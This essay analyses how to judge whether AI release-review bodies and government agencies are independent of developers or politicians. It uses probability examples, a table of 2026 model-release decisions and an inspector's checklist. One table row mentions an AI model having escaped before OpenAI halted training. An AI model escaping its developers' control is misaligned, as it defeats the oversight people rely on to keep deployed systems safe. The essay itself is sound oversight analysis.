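A government agency might be captive to a president who wants to hurt Larkmoor. Suppose such an agency would refuse 60 per cent of Larkmoor's risky models, while an independent agency would still refuse 20 per cent. If the agency is initially as likely to be independent as captive, a refusal now lowers the probability that it is independent to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60), or 25 per cent, and an approval raises it to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.40), or 67 per cent.

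A decision is informative about a body's independence only when it goes against the party that the observer suspects the body of serving. Refusing a release hurts the developer, but it doesn't show independence from the president if he wants the release blocked.

An observer who can't tell which loyalty to suspect might start by assigning a probability of one third each to the body being independent, loyal to the developer or loyal to the government. After one refusal, the probability of loyalty to the developer falls to 1 per cent, that of loyalty to the government rises to 74 per cent, and that of independence falls to 25 per cent.

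By this reasoning, the Commerce Department's decision to lift its controls on Fable 5 is better evidence against political loyalty than its decision to impose them. But Anthropic first made several promises to the government, so the administration may have given up little by lifting the controls.

### Models that never reach the reviewer

Developers learn what a strict body rejects. Suppose an independent committee would refuse 20 of Larkmoor's 100 risky models, but Larkmoor's staff recognise 15 of those in advance and withdraw them. The committee then sees 85 models and refuses five, about 6 per cent. If we initially thought the committee was 50 per cent likely to be independent, ten approvals in a row would lower that probability only to 38 per cent.

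A committee that deterred every bad submission would never refuse anything, so its list of decisions would look like a captive committee's. The two would differ in what Larkmoor did before the committee decided. A developer has little reason to withdraw a model from a committee that approves everything, so a withdrawal for fear of refusal is evidence that the committee is independent.

Someone checking the committee should ask for a list of every model that had a planned launch date, including any the committee never saw. For each model that Larkmoor withdrew or repaired, they should also ask for the dated drafts and messages that explain why.

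Developers can also withhold a model from a reviewer. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The companies may have had reasons unrelated to the likely results, but the institute can't report flaws in a model it can't test. A body that relies on voluntary submissions should therefore publish how many models it requested and how many it received.

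### Conditions in place of refusals

A body can approve every model and still be a real check if it makes the developer change them first. But a condition has no effect if the developer already planned to meet it. For example, if Larkmoor's draft plan of 3 February includes a filter, the committee changes nothing by requiring that filter on 10 February. Making Larkmoor remove a web-browsing tool that its sales team has promised to three banks would be a real check, because Larkmoor would lose something it wanted.

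An inspector can request the launch plan and safety case as they stood the day before the review and on launch day. The differences show what the review may have changed, and the minutes should show who asked for each change. The same comparison could work for training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before frontier training runs continue. If developers keep every dated version, an inspector can see whether a reviewer's objection led to a new safeguard.

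A refusal can also turn into a conditional approval. Anthropic first withheld Mythos from the public, then released a version of it several months later, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had added filters before that release. But if the only change between a refusal and an approval is that a competitor has launched, the refusal is much weaker evidence of independence.

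### Secret records

Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested delays, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many models the committee reviewed. If each delay counts as a refusal, the figures above imply that an initial 50 per cent probability that the committee is independent would rise to 99 per cent if it reviewed ten risky models, stay about the same if it reviewed 30, and fall to about 1 per cent if it reviewed 50.

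Published cases are also a biased sample, because a developer may announce that it held back a model and get credit for it, but developers don't announce that a committee approved a launch after a short meeting.

A body could publish yearly totals of submissions, approvals, conditions and refusals without revealing anything useful to an attacker. To judge individual decisions, an inspector needs dated minutes and any written dissents. The dates matter because someone writing minutes after an accident can make the members look more careful than they were. Dissents show that at least one member examined the evidence and disagreed. The inspector should then check whether that member is still on the committee.

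Other safety agencies publish much more. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) contrasts the American AI testing centre, which has stopped publishing its research, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

A court may obtain records that a company would not volunteer. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. Minutes of OpenAI's release reviews could support or weaken that allegation.

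### Refusals that suit the developer

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, though it had kept updating Mythos and Fable. Amodei described the delays as costly and argued that six weeks is a substantial time because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

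Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't prove that the delay cost the company nothing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, notes that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy them.

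The post's better objection is that outsiders can't verify the delay, since only Anthropic's own documents give the original and new dates. The post also cites the company's October prospectus, which lists a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so its inclusion makes it more credible that Anthropic moved the date. The prospectus also means Anthropic had already chosen a delay when Amodei presented one as an example to the industry.

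Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, or is forced into a decision. Mythos is probably the best example in Anthropic's favour. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had likely lost a significant part of its several-month lead by holding the model back from February to June. However, this is his own estimate, and he published it months after the decision.

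A refusal is weaker evidence of independence if it was convenient for the company. If a captive committee would agree to a convenient delay 15 per cent of the time, one such delay raises the probability that the committee is independent from 50 per cent to only 57 per cent. An inspector should check whether a delay was convenient by looking for the launch plan and revenue forecast from before the decision. If Larkmoor's computers could not have served customers until March, a refusal in January cost it almost nothing.

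Overruled recommendations are even more useful. The inspector should ask for every case in which the final decision-maker went against the reviewers' recommendation. A committee that stops a launch after management has recommended it in writing has clearly acted against management's wishes.

### The main decisions of 2026

The table below includes restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to the United States (Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026). It announced a public release for 9 July, so the restriction lasted about two weeks (Digital Journal, *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze*, 2026). In September, Google decided to keep Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety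 concerns*, 2026).

| Decision | Who decided | Whom it cost | Published reasons | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April: only trusted organisations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic, in sales and lead | Yes | Moderate evidence of management's restraint |
| 12 June: order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Anthropic and its customers | Not in detail | Strong against loyalty to the developer, weak against loyalty to the government |
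| 26 June: limited launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI, for about two weeks | Not in detail | Moderate against officials' loyalty to the developer, weak against loyalty to the government |
| 30 June: end of the controls on Anthropic's models | Commerce Department | Any official who wanted to punish Anthropic | In part | Weak to moderate against political loyalty, because Anthropic made promises first |
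| September: release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Nobody at OpenAI | Yes | Weak evidence of captivity, since it is one approval of a risky model |
| September: 11-day halt to training and testing | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes | Moderate evidence of restraint, but only after a model had escaped |
| 28 September: no release for GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI; the person or body is unknown | OpenAI, though the timing helped it | Briefly | Moderate for management, none for the board committee |
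| 30 September: no public release yet for Gemini 4 Argon | Google; the person or body is unknown | Google | In general terms | Weak, because outsiders don't know who objected |
| 30 November: delay to Anthropic's next training run | Anthropic | Disputed | Yes, at length | Weak to moderate evidence of management's restraint |

Most of the decisions in this table are refusals or delays because those make news. The table omits the year's many ordinary approvals, so an observer who based the calculation on it alone would overestimate independence.

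In June, officials restricted models that two developers wanted to sell. In the later cases of restraint, the developer's own management held the model back. The public record of 2026 contains no case where a board committee, a trust or an outside assessor demonstrably stopped a launch that management still wanted. Kolter's two delays may be such cases, but outsiders cannot match them to a model.

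### What governance ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, four of them in a category called governance and accountability. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, but a panel of seven outside experts assigns the grades. The July edition gave these for governance:

| Developer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
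| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The Future of Life Institute's comments are more useful than its grades. It recommends removing OpenAI leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It finds no procedure at xAI linking a breach of a capability threshold to a release decision. Someone setting up an oversight body can check a draft charter against all three criticisms.

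The index is based mainly on published documents and a company survey, so it measures formal independence and openness better than independence in practice. Five of the nine companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that discloses nothing may score badly even if its staff can stop a launch, though outsiders also have no reason to trust such a company. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Mistral, which came last overall, replied that the index didn't suit its approach to developing models.

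The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index covers only the first of the nine decisions in the table. The institute also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F. And a good grade doesn't certify that a company's models are safe in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out.

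A rating can reasonably change the odds an observer starts from, but a modest record of decisions soon matters more. Suppose a good rating moves the starting probability of independence to 60 per cent and a bad one moves it to 30 per cent. After one costly refusal, they become 97 and 90 per cent. After ten approvals of risky models, they instead become 15 and 5 per cent.

### Checklist for reading a record

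The evidence that should change an observer's mind most comes first. An item that a body withholds without a good reason counts against it.

1. **A refusal that cost the developer.** Did the body stop or delay a risky launch that management wanted, and did management obey? Request the launch plan from before the review, the dated decision and the actual release date.
2. **A decision that cost the government.** If the suspected loyalty is political, did the body approve a model the government wanted to block, or block one it wanted released? Request any messages from ministers or the president's staff before the decision.
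3. **Overruled warnings.** Did anyone release a model after reviewers had called it unsafe? Request the original wording, the name of the person who overruled it and that person's reasons.
4. **The full count.** How many risky models did the body review, and how many did it approve? Two refusals mean little without this number.
5. **Changes made after review.** Did the developer add safeguards or drop features it had not planned to? Compare the documents from before the review with those from launch day.
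6. **Withdrawn models.** Did the developer drop or repair a model because it expected a refusal? Request the drafts and messages from that time.
7. **Equal treatment.** Did the body apply the same standard to a similar model from another company? Request both sets of test results.
8. **Minutes and dissents.** Did members see the raw evidence and disagree about it in writing? Check whether the dissenters kept their seats.
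9. **Outside reports.** What did assessors ask for and not receive? Request the number of redactions and of statements the developer declined to confirm.
10. **The written rules.** Who appoints, removes and pays the members? The answers show only formal independence.
11. **Governance ratings.** Use them to choose the starting odds and to find gaps in the rules, and check when their evidence ends.
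12. **Approvals of harmless models, and the developer's praise for its own reviewers.** Give these almost no weight, because an observer would expect both from a captive body as well.
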